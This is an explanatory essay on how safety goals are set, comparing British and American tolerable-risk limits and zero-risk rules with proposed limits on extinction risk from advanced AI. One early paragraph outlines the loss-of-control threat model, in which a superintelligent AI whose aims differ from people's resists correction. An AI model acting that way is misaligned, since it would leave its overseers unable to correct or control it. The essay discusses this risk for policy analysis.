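# Tolerable-risk and zero-risk safety goals for advanced AI

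## What a safety goal is and how other industries set one

A safety goal is a statement of how safe an activity must be before it may go ahead or continue. Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and chemical plants have set numerical goals, usually after long argument and sometimes after an accident. Nobody has yet settled on a goal for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), whose possible harms include human extinction. Some people would let the work proceed if the risk is below a certain level (the tolerable-risk framing). Others aim to eliminate the risk, or would forbid the work while more than a negligible risk remains (the zero-risk framing).

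A safety goal can be stated without a number, as in "no single failure shall cause loss of life", an example from *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). Most goals in other industries do contain a number, and that number is easy to misread.

### Risk and its units

Safety engineers use "risk" for the combination of two things: how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define it this way, and they call a limit on the combination a risk threshold. One of their examples is a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. (AI companies' own safety frameworks mostly set limits on what a system can do instead.)

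A probability of harm needs a unit, such as per year or per ride. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), chooses the unit to suit the hazard. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) gives the risk of injury at a fairground as 1 in 2,326,000 per ride, but lists road accidents per kilometre and deaths from cancer per year. The choice of unit can change how large a risk seems. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year sounds small, but over fifty years it adds up to about 1 in 200. If 300 reactors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident in a year, there will be one about every 33 years on average.

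With AI, too, a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the chance of catastrophe could apply to each year, to each new model, or to the whole development of the technology. If it applied to each model, and companies released fifty models whose risks were independent, the total risk could reach nearly 5 percent.

Some risk figures are best estimates and others are upper bounds. The Open University warns students that a "one in a million" risk is often an upper bound, and that the true risk may be much lower or zero. A regulator who compares one company's upper bound with another's best estimate could draw the wrong conclusion about which is safer.

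Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The worry that AI poses such a risk begins with the fact that developers train it on data and feedback instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, so they cannot be sure what it will aim at in new situations. If such a system became a superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks, and its aims differed from people's, it might resist correction and people might be unable to regain control. Koessler and colleagues (2024) described loss of control as a more speculative concern than criminals using AI for cyberattacks or terrorists using it to acquire biological weapons. Researchers still disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

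### The British tolerability framework

HSE first published its approach in 1988, for nuclear power stations. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, had recommended giving the public a plain account of nuclear risks and how they compare with other risks. In 2001 HSE extended the framework to workplace hazards in general, and still relies on it.

The framework sorts risks into three regions. The top one is the unacceptable region, where HSE rules out an activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue it. The bottom one is the broadly acceptable region, where risks are about as small as those people treat as trivial in daily life. Regulators do not usually ask for further reductions there, but the legal duty to take reasonably practicable precautions still applies.

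The tolerable region lies between them. HSE uses "tolerable" to mean that society will live with a risk to secure a benefit, such as jobs or electricity, on certain conditions. It distinguishes this from "acceptable". The risk must be properly assessed on the best available evidence. The operator must keep the residual risk, which remains after safeguards, as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The risk must also be reviewed from time to time, in case new knowledge or techniques make further cuts possible.

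ALARP has a fairly exact legal meaning, which comes from a 1949 case, *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*. An employer must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, and may decline a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. For this comparison, HSE in 2001 valued preventing one death at about £1 million, which is equivalent to an average person paying about £10 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. A precaution that cuts the yearly risk of death by that much for each of 1,000 workers prevents an average of a hundredth of a death a year, which is worth £10,000. If the precaution cost £15,000 a year, an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it, but ALARP would probably require it, because £15,000 is not grossly more than £10,000. HSE sets no general multiple at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, and it does not accept an employer's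 inability to afford a measure as a reason to omit it.

For the boundaries between the regions, HSE gives these figures for an individual's risk of death:

- 1 in 1,000 a year is the most that is tolerable for workers, apart from fairly exceptional groups.
- 1 in 10,000 a year is the most that is tolerable for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them.
- 1 in a million a year, for workers and the public alike, marks the top of the broadly acceptable region.

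HSE justifies the lowest figure by comparing it with the background risk of death from all causes, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. An extra 1 in a million hardly changes that risk. HSE took the upper limits from its work on nuclear power, and explains that they suit the activities that are hardest to control and reflect international agreements. Most British industries are far below these limits. In 1999/2000 the death rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, about a twentieth of the limit for workers.

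HSE also describes all these numbers as guidelines to be applied with common sense, and public concern can override them. Gas leaks, fires and carbon monoxide poisoning killed about 1 person in 1,510,000 a year in the late 1990s, which is inside the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took strict action, because some people died where landlords had skipped cheap safety checks.

### Nuclear reactors and aircraft

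Before 1975, American nuclear regulators had no method for calculating the overall risk from a reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. They worked from cautious assumptions about hypothetical accidents. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the presidential commission that investigated told the NRC to explain its safety philosophy better. The NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986, after several drafts.

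The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two qualitative safety goals for nuclear plants. Plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual. Their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks. The NRC also set numerical objectives. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. If other accidents killed 1 person in 2,000 each year, a reactor should add no more than 1 in 2 million to that annual risk. A similar 0.1 percent objective covers cancer deaths among people within ten miles.

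An engineer cannot easily design a valve to meet a target like that, so the NRC also used figures for failures of the plant itself. In 1990 it endorsed a benchmark of less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) for severe damage to the core. For new designs, it also accepted an objective that the containment building fail in no more than one in ten such accidents. A design that meets both targets has a chance of less than 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year that the core is severely damaged and the containment fails.

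Another of these figures gave more trouble. The 1986 policy proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, without defining a large release. NRC staff spent years on a definition. They concluded that any version would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to stand for, and in 1993 the NRC let them stop. An earlier version of the policy, in 1983, had left out sabotage altogether because nobody had a basis for measuring the risk. Even in an industry with decades of engineering data, then, some of the numbers were much softer than they looked. (The computer scientist Stuart Russell has since used nuclear limits as a starting point for AI.)

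For fifty years, American radiation rules have combined a maximum dose with a duty to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", which is closely related to ALARP. In July 2026, the NRC proposed keeping the dose limits but replacing the duty (NRC 2026). Its chairman said the change would remove ambiguity without lowering the standard, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026), and one consultant complained that the duty had made regulation a "moving target". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, replied that parts of the proposal could let some doses rise while staying within the limits. An operator that only has to meet a limit can stop reducing doses once it does.

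Koessler and colleagues report that in the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. If a particular failure had exactly that probability, a fleet flying ten million hours a year would suffer it about once a century. The limit covers failures of the aircraft's systems, not other causes of crashes, such as pilot error.

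### When one accident can kill many people

Individual risk does not reflect how many people are exposed to a hazard, or whether they would die one at a time or all at once. A chemical plant that exposes each neighbour to a 1 in a million chance of death a year poses the same individual risk whether ten people live nearby or ten thousand. Regulators therefore also use frequency-and-fatalities curves (FN-curves), which plot how often accidents might kill N or more people against N.

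HSE fixes one point on such a curve. It treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a cluster of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk there, and ministers decided it was just tolerable after improvements.

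Setting limits for larger accidents requires choosing how steeply the line falls. The simplest choice gives every death equal weight, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. The nuclear company General Atomic proposed a slope of this kind for property damage. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed a steeper one, with a "risk aversion" coefficient of 1.2, to give companies a reason to reduce the catastrophic potential of accidents. If the coefficient acts as an exponent on the number of deaths, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as nearly 4,000 deaths, and each tenfold rise in deaths requires the accident to be about sixteen times rarer. The top row of the table is HSE's starting point, and the other rows are calculated from it under both rules.

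| Deaths in one accident | Highest tolerable frequency, equal weight per death | Highest tolerable frequency, exponent of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 a year | about 1 in 79,000 a year |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 a year | about 1 in 1.3 million a year |

Either column is reasonable. Someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths will prefer equal weights, because a hundred accidents that kill one person each then count the same as one accident that kills a hundred. But a large disaster can do damage beyond the deaths, by overwhelming hospitals or emptying a town, and the public reacts to it differently. The NRC's 1986 goals give no extra weight to large accidents. HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not hold even for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

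The distinction between individual and collective risk matters most when everyone is exposed to the same accident. If eight billion people each ran a separate 1 in a million risk of death every year, about 8,000 of them would die annually. If there were instead a 1 in a million chance each year of one accident killing everyone, each person's risk would be the same, but nobody would die in nearly every year and the accident would kill all eight billion if it happened.

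### What these limits depend on

All of these systems rely on experience. HSE can estimate the risk of a major fire because it knows how many happened in earlier years. Estimates are less reliable for rarer accidents, and the NRC admitted in 1986 that some of its uncertainties came from a "direct lack of severe accident experience". It could still study Three Mile Island and count how often pumps and valves fail. There is no record of human extinctions to draw on, and the fact that none has happened is weak evidence of safety, since nobody would be alive to observe otherwise. Near misses and smaller failures can fill part of the gap, but only to the extent that a large accident would develop in the same way.

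Learning from an accident also requires survivors. After several fatal accidents with tower cranes, HSE investigated the mechanical failures and worked with the industry to revise the British safety standard. After the fire at the Buncefield oil depot in 2005, which injured more than 40 people and cost an estimated £1 billion, an inquiry led to new principles for how company boards oversee safety. The periodic review that HSE requires of a tolerable risk likewise assumes that if the first assessment is wrong, someone will still be able to correct it.

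Compensation is the third support. Courts can fine a company, insurers can pay its victims, and the prospect of both gives managers a reason to be careful. But nobody would be left to claim or pay compensation after an extinction, and insurers only cover much smaller accidents. According to the NRC, the most they would cover around 1980 was an accident with a frequency of about 1 in 100,000 and potential damage of $300 million.

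HSE left room for hazards that no numerical limit can make tolerable. In explaining why comparing costs and benefits is not enough, it wrote that society regards some risks as unacceptable because their consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". It gave no figure for how extreme the consequences must be. HSE then described bans on substances such as 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, but the reason for those bans was different. The substances were already harming workers and were very hard to control.

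## What people mean by zero risk

People who ask for "zero risk" can mean at least four different things:

- Literal zero: nobody may do the thing if it has any probability at all of causing the harm.
- A conditional ban: nobody may do it until someone has shown, by a stated test, that it is safe.
- Zero as a direction: people may do it, but they must keep reducing the harm and never treat any level as good enough.
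- Negligible risk: a probability below some cut-off counts as zero.

American food law contains examples of literal zero, a conditional ban and negligible risk, and regulators and courts have argued for decades about when each applies. Sweden's policy on road deaths is the best-known example of zero as a goal to work toward.

### The Delaney Clause

In the 1950s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed food to contain small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer. James Delaney, a congressman from New York, complained that this had opened a door that "should be slammed shut and locked", according to the federal Ninth Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Les v. Reilly* (1992). Congress passed the Delaney Clause for food additives in 1958 and extended it to colourings in 1960. It bars the FDA from approving an additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small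 the dose or large the benefit.

In another appeal, *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit examined why Congress had been so strict. Arthur Flemming, the health secretary, had testified that nobody knew how to set a safe dose of a carcinogen, and he promised to come back to Congress if scientists worked it out. Congress also thought it was giving up very little. Delaney said that colourings had no value except "eye appeal". Flemming's argument applies fairly well to AI, because nobody can yet say how capable an AI system can safely be. But Delaney's argument doesn't carry over, because many people expect much more from AI than from colourings.

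By the 1980s, toxicologists could estimate such risks. In 1986 the FDA approved two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had estimated the lifetime risk of cancer at 1 in 19 billion at worst for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red one. The FDA called this "effectively no risk", and indicated that it would treat any lifetime risk below 1 in a million the same way. The consumer group Public Citizen sued. The judges agreed that the risks were trivial. They cited an estimate that eating one peanut containing the permitted level of aflatoxin, a toxin from mould, every 250 days carries a lifetime risk of 1 in a million. They still ruled against the FDA, because Congress had allowed no exception for trivial risks.

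Those figures are for one person. If all 240 million Americans of the time had used the orange dye, the chance of even one extra case of cancer would have been about 1 in 80. The red dye could have caused about 27 cases, and a dye at the FDA's cut-off could have caused about 240.

A strict rule can also make people less safe. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that a company barred from using a carcinogenic dye with a 1 in 20 million risk might switch to one that is toxic in some other way and has a 1 in 10 million risk. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made a similar complaint in the 1992 case, when it wanted to keep four carcinogenic pesticides in use because their risks were negligible. It cited a National Academy of Sciences study suggesting that the clause could bar some pesticides because they become concentrated during food processing, while allowing others that carry a higher cancer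 risk but don't become concentrated. The Ninth Circuit replied that only Congress could change the law.

Congress did so in 1996, but only for pesticides, whose residues now have to meet a standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm". The EPA may allow slightly more residue if the pesticide prevents a greater health risk or a serious disruption of the food supply. This exception comes close to a tolerable-risk goal. The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* notes that, contrary to many reports at the time, the Delaney Clause still applied to all other additives.

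The Delaney Clause is still in use. The FDA (2025) withdrew its approval of Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye for food and medicines, because high doses cause cancer in male rats. The mechanism does not occur in humans, and the FDA found no scientific support for claims that the dye endangers people, but it acted "as a matter of law". Food companies have until January 2027 to change their recipes, so even this rule did not remove the dye at once. In 2026 the agency cited the clause again when it withdrew approvals for three solvents used in colourings or in making them, according to Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Revokes Authorizations for Certain Chemicals Used in Food Color Additives* (2026).

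The Delaney Clause is about as close to a literal zero-risk rule as a law gets, but it doesn't cover carcinogens that tests have missed or those that occur naturally in food.

### Bans that last until someone shows safety

Under the same food law, an additive is unsafe by default. Unless an exemption applies, a company may not use it until the government has issued a regulation on how to use it safely, and the government may not issue one if the data fail to establish safety. An additive whose safety is in doubt therefore stays off the market even if nobody has shown that it does harm. The Delaney Clause, by contrast, applies only once there is evidence of harm, and it then bans the additive regardless of any evidence about the dose.

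How much risk a conditional ban allows depends on the test for lifting it. If companies had to prove that harm was impossible, the ban would amount to literal zero risk and would never end, while a standard of reasonable certainty would allow some risk. Anyone who wants to ban a technology until it is safe therefore has to say how safe it must be and who decides whether it meets that standard.

### Vision Zero

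In 1997, Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, a policy with the goal that eventually nobody should die or be seriously injured in road traffic. Rather than banning cars, the policy made road designers responsible for planning around the mistakes that drivers predictably make. For example, they put wire barriers between oncoming lanes and try to keep cars to about 30 kilometres an hour where they might hit pedestrians, because most people survive a collision at that speed. Road deaths fell from 541 in 1997 to 221 in 2019, though safer cars account for some of the decline, and deaths also fell in countries without such a policy. Sweden also fell far short of its goal of halving deaths by 2007.

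Critics called Vision Zero's goal irrational because nobody could reach it. In 1999, the Norwegian road-safety researcher Rune Elvik objected that spending enough to eliminate road deaths might make a country's people so much poorer that their general health suffered and total deaths rose. Holger Rosencrantz, Karin Edvardsson and Sven Ove Hansson defended Vision Zero in 2007. They argued that a goal is meant to guide and motivate people, and that it can do this without being fully attainable, as long as people can get closer to it and measure their progress.

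Vision Zero seems to pass that test. Anyone can count road deaths, and a planner choosing between two junction designs knows which one better serves the goal. Elvik's objection applies to a government that would spend any amount, which Sweden has not done. In practice, Vision Zero resembles Britain's ALARP duty, except that planners may never declare the remaining deaths acceptable.

The defence works less well for human extinction, because nobody can measure progress with a count that stays at zero until it is too late to act. People who adopted zero as a direction for AI would have to measure something else, such as how often a model disobeys its instructions in tests, and hope that the risk of extinction falls with it.

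### The taxi and the bridge

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi ride with two close family members. A bridge ahead has begun to rise to let a ship through, and the driver offers to jump the gap. This would save five minutes, at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger refuses. But if the driver proposed some other manoeuvre, with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal accident, Häggström would not object. (If eight billion people had each tried it once a second since the Big Bang, there would most likely not have been a single fatal accident.)

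Under literal zero, the passenger would have to refuse both. They also could not have taken the taxi or even crossed a street. Häggström thinks crossing a street has more than a 10⁻³⁰ chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, and he points to the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 that led to the First World War. Nobody can live by literal zero as a general rule, though a country can apply it to something as dispensable as a dye.

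A negligible-risk rule rejects the jump and allows the manoeuvre, as most people would want. But the two probabilities differ by a factor of 10²⁸, and the cut-off must lie somewhere between them. Häggström gives no figure for his limit on the risk of human extinction caused by AI, saying only that it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

Under a conditional ban, the driver would have to show that a manoeuvre was safe before trying it. The taxi examples leave out this step because Häggström stipulates the probabilities. He points out that nobody has reliable figures for the risk of releasing a new AI model. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model, which combines a conditional ban with something like a negligible-risk test.

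If zero risk is treated as a direction to move in, the city would put a barrier in front of the bridge so that the next impatient driver couldn't try the jump. That would be worth doing, but it doesn't help the passenger decide what to do now. A company with a finished model also has to make an immediate decision.

### What opponents of superintelligence ask for

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a short open letter called the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on building superintelligence, which would end only once scientists broadly agreed that the work would be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, as Nolan (2025)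 reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter in late 2025.

The Statement's ban is conditional, and the test for ending it is loosely worded. "Safely" could mean anything from no possible accident to a risk that most experts would tolerate, and the signatories may well disagree about it. Nolan described an accompanying poll as about "provably safe" superintelligence, which is a stricter standard than the Statement's. The test also requires broad consensus rather than unanimity, so the ban could end while some scientists still thought the risk was high.

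The condition about public support does not depend on the size of the risk. If every scientist agreed that superintelligence was perfectly safe but most people still did not want it, the prohibition would stay in place.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades, is more pessimistic than many of those signatories. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) describes human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. MIRI wants nobody to build it "at minimum until a scientific consensus exists" that people can do so without destroying themselves. It thinks finding a way could easily take several generations of researchers.

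Four of its staff have drafted an international treaty for such a halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call a 10 percent chance of extinction "unacceptable". They point out that the nuclear industry and other fields take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Such risks would be a few hundredths of one percent, but the paper does not propose that or any other figure as a limit for AI.

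The treaty's details also show that they are not asking for literally zero risk. It would ban training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller training runs could go ahead freely. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, so they accept some risk from the runs they would allow. They also concede that the treaty could open some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think fewer than the present course does. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the main purpose in the treaty's preamble is to "reduce" the risk of extinction.

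MIRI therefore also wants a conditional ban. Its estimate of the risk is so high that its exact tolerance hardly matters for now. Someone who would accept a 5 percent chance of extinction but shared MIRI's forecast would want the same ban today. Much of the disagreement between MIRI and people who would let the work continue is about how large the risk is, and they could settle that part without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable.

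In *AGI Ruin* (2022), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he was not demanding certainty that a powerful AI would kill no one. He would accept a less than 50 percent chance that it killed more than a billion people, if it could also carry out a "pivotal act", meaning something that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Lower odds of killing fewer people "would be a nice luxury". He added that anyone who could get the risk of extinction well below near certainty could probably get it under 5 percent with slightly more effort.

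Yudkowsky's remark does not fit any of the four meanings of zero risk. It would be absurdly lax as a safety goal for normal times, but he was comparing it with the death of everyone, which he expected otherwise. In 2022 he argued that people could not simply decide against building such systems, because the chips were everywhere and the knowledge kept spreading, so a less careful group would build one within a few years. If that is right, a fifty percent chance of killing a billion people is a great improvement. Accepting that risk would make no sense if the world could stop building these systems, as MIRI now asks it to, so the remark is little evidence of what risk he would accept under a working ban.

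None of these texts requires the risk to be literally zero. The Statement and MIRI's position are zero-risk goals if "safely" and "without destroying ourselves" mean that only a negligible risk remains. If a consensus of scientists could accept a 1 percent risk, both are tolerable-risk goals that start with a ban. Either way, developers would have to stop while scientists still disagree about how large the risk is.

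### Zero-risk bias

Psychologists use the term "zero-risk bias" for the habit of eliminating one risk completely when the same effort could prevent more harm elsewhere. Jonathan Baron, Rajeev Gowda and Howard Kunreuther studied it in 1993 with questionnaires about cleaning up hazardous waste. In one scenario, one site caused eight cases of cancer a year and a second caused four, and respondents ranked three cleanup plans. Two of the plans prevented six cases a year. The third prevented only five, but these included all four cases at the second site. Forty-two percent of respondents ranked the third plan above at least one of the other two.

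Some of them may have had a sensible reason, such as sparing one community any further worry. But anyone who chose the plan just to bring the risk at one site to zero was accepting one more case of cancer a year.

Some supporters of a ban on superintelligence may feel the same attraction to zero. That could help explain their view, but it would not show that the view is wrong. The respondents made a mistake because the list included a better plan, which they could have identified by adding up the cases. To show that supporters of a ban are making the same mistake, someone would have to name a plan with a lower total risk of human extinction.

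Whether there is such a plan depends on how AI would affect other dangers. Suppose that without superintelligence, the risk of extinction from other causes, such as engineered pandemics, is 8 percent. Building it adds a 4 percent risk but cuts the other risks to 2 percent. The total is then about 6 percent, and people who insist on a ban are like the respondents who chose the worst clean-up plan. If superintelligence cuts the other risks only to 7 percent, the total is about 11 percent and the ban is safer. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

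The questionnaire is also about the last step from a small risk to none. The signatories of the Statement and MIRI mostly want to reduce a risk they believe is large to one that scientists agree is safe to take, and someone can want that without caring about reaching zero. Waste sites also differ from extinction in that officials who clean up the wrong site first can clean up the other one the following year.

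## Where numerical limits for extinction risk come from

Neither MIRI nor Häggström says what risk of extinction from AI would be low enough. Others have proposed figures for AI or for other dangers to the whole planet. Some started with a limit from another industry, some counted expected deaths, and some looked for cases where scientists had already risked everyone's lives. Economists have also modelled how much risk faster growth would justify, and researchers in Australia have surveyed the public. The figures range from 2 percent in total to 1 in ten billion trillion a year.

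### Scaling a limit from nuclear power

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, explained his limit to Damian Whitworth in late 2025, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. He said that if the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

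His starting figure is a thousand times stricter than the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for severe core damage. Applying the same reasoning to that benchmark would allow an extinction risk of up to 1 in 100,000 a year.

Russell has also reached his limit of 1 in 100 million from other starting points. At a conference in Munich, he started from a 1 in a million risk of meltdown, according to Koch in *Germansplaining*. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) includes a statement he released on 2 December 2025, asking companies to prove that the annual risk of losing control of AI was 1 in 100 million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". On the same day, he testified before the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and defended the figure by comparing it with the background risk from asteroids,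 as PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reported. Because he arrived at the same number each time, it probably reflects his judgement of what people would accept more than any one calculation.

The step from a meltdown to extinction is the least secure part of Russell's argument. He makes the limit 10 to 100 times stricter because extinction is worse, but he doesn't explain why the factor should be that small. Even if a meltdown killed 80,000 people, which is a pessimistic assumption, extinction would kill 100,000 times as many. A rule that gave every death equal weight would therefore set the limit at 1 in a trillion a year, which is stricter than Russell's.

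A number's authority also comes from the process used to set it, which doesn't carry over when another industry borrows the number. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, traces aviation's one-in-a-billion standard to a consensus among experts. It argues that some new uses of AI, such as emergency response, have neither a consensus on acceptable failure rates nor an accident record from which to derive them. Extinction risk also has no agreed limit and no accident record from which to derive one.

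### Is AI 100,000 times too dangerous?

Russell's multiples imply a present risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is 100,000 times his looser limit and a million times his stricter one. The company heads Whitworth quotes gave much higher numbers, from 10 percent for Google's Sundar Pichai to 25 percent for Anthropic's Dario Amodei, but those are total risks with no end date. In Munich, Russell got a factor of 10 million by comparing a total risk of 1 in 10 with his limit of 1 in 100 million, which is a yearly figure.

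Risk estimates can be compared fairly only if the period they cover is known. If the yearly chance *h* stays the same for *n* years, the total chance *p* is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ, so *h* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*). A few estimates have an end date. According to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the average forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus in March 2026 was a 5 percent chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points.

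The table converts both estimates, and adds what the executives' figures would mean if they covered the period to 2100.

| Total risk from AI | Average risk per year | Multiple of 1 in 100 million | Multiple of 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent by 2100 (Metaculus) | 1 in 2,500 | 41,000 | 410,000 |
| 10 percent by 2100 | 1 in 710 | 140,000 | 1.4 million |
| 25 percent by 2100 | 1 in 260 | 380,000 | 3.8 million |
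| 10 percent within ten years (Hubinger) | 1 in 95 | 1 million | 10 million |

Russell's claim is fairly accurate. It is about right for a 10 percent risk by the end of the century, somewhat high for the Metaculus forecast and too low for Hubinger's. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists 0.01 percent as the upper bound for Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the danger is remote. Even that risk, if it ran to 2100, would be about 130 times Russell's looser limit.

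Two caveats apply. First, assuming a constant yearly risk is convenient, but much of the danger may fall in the year or two after someone first builds superintelligence. If all of a 10 percent risk fell in one year, the Munich factor of 10 million would be correct for that year. Second, the estimates may refer to different things. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who give a probability of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

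### Counting expected deaths

Häggström tries a more direct calculation. If a new AI model has a 1 in a million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths (the average over many imaginary repetitions) is 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) uses the same method to calculate that mathematicians would save over eight million lives on average if they could cut the risk by 0.1 percent.

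To set a numerical limit on extinction risk this way, someone has to decide how many expected deaths a project may cause. With a world population of about 8 billion, keeping expected deaths below one requires an extinction risk below 1 in 8 billion. If a society would accept 80 expected deaths for the sake of the project, the limit is 1 in 100 million.

Häggström doubts that the calculation can settle the matter, because it is close to Pascal's Wager. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that even a small chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything a person gives up by believing in God. When the reward is large enough, its probability hardly matters, and the same argument works just as well for any invented god.

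Extinction is a finite loss, but multiplying it by its probability still gives unstable results. Nobody can tell a 1 in a million risk of extinction from a 1 in a billion risk by looking at an AI model, yet the first means 8,000 expected deaths and the second means 8. The result also depends on whether future people are counted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in future. When Häggström uses that number instead of the present population, the expected deaths from a 1 in a million risk rise from 8,000 to 10 billion. Under some of Bostrom's larger estimates, which assume that people colonise other galaxies or run minds on computers, even a 10⁻³⁰ risk gives trillions of expected deaths. Häggström thinks crossing a street carries a bigger risk of global catastrophe than that. Anyone who took the calculation literally would therefore have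 to stay at home, but they would have no good reason to do that either, because staying in might also have some tiny chance of causing or preventing a catastrophe.

There are ways to keep tiny probabilities of enormous death tolls from dominating the calculation, but they have drawbacks. People could ignore every probability below a cut-off, such as 1 in a million, but the risks of many projects just under it could then add up without anybody counting them. They could also cap how bad an outcome can be in the calculation, in which case any deaths beyond the cap would make no difference. Häggström gives expected deaths "very serious weight" without treating them as decisive.

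The objection applies only to tiny probabilities. A 10 percent chance of killing eight billion people comes to 800 million expected deaths, and calculating expected deaths is reasonable at that probability. The instability makes it hard to set an exact limit, but anyone who believes the higher estimates of AI risk still has little reason to be reassured.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

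In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group of colleagues in Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, so if a bomb made the air hot enough for fusion, the reaction might heat the surrounding air and spread across the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterwards became head of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, was alarmed enough to travel to see his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in an interview published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015).

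Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out a fuller calculation in a report dated 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation, and chose the more dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure. The losses were always larger, according to the report's summary, as quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. They still ended the report by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory showed that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances.

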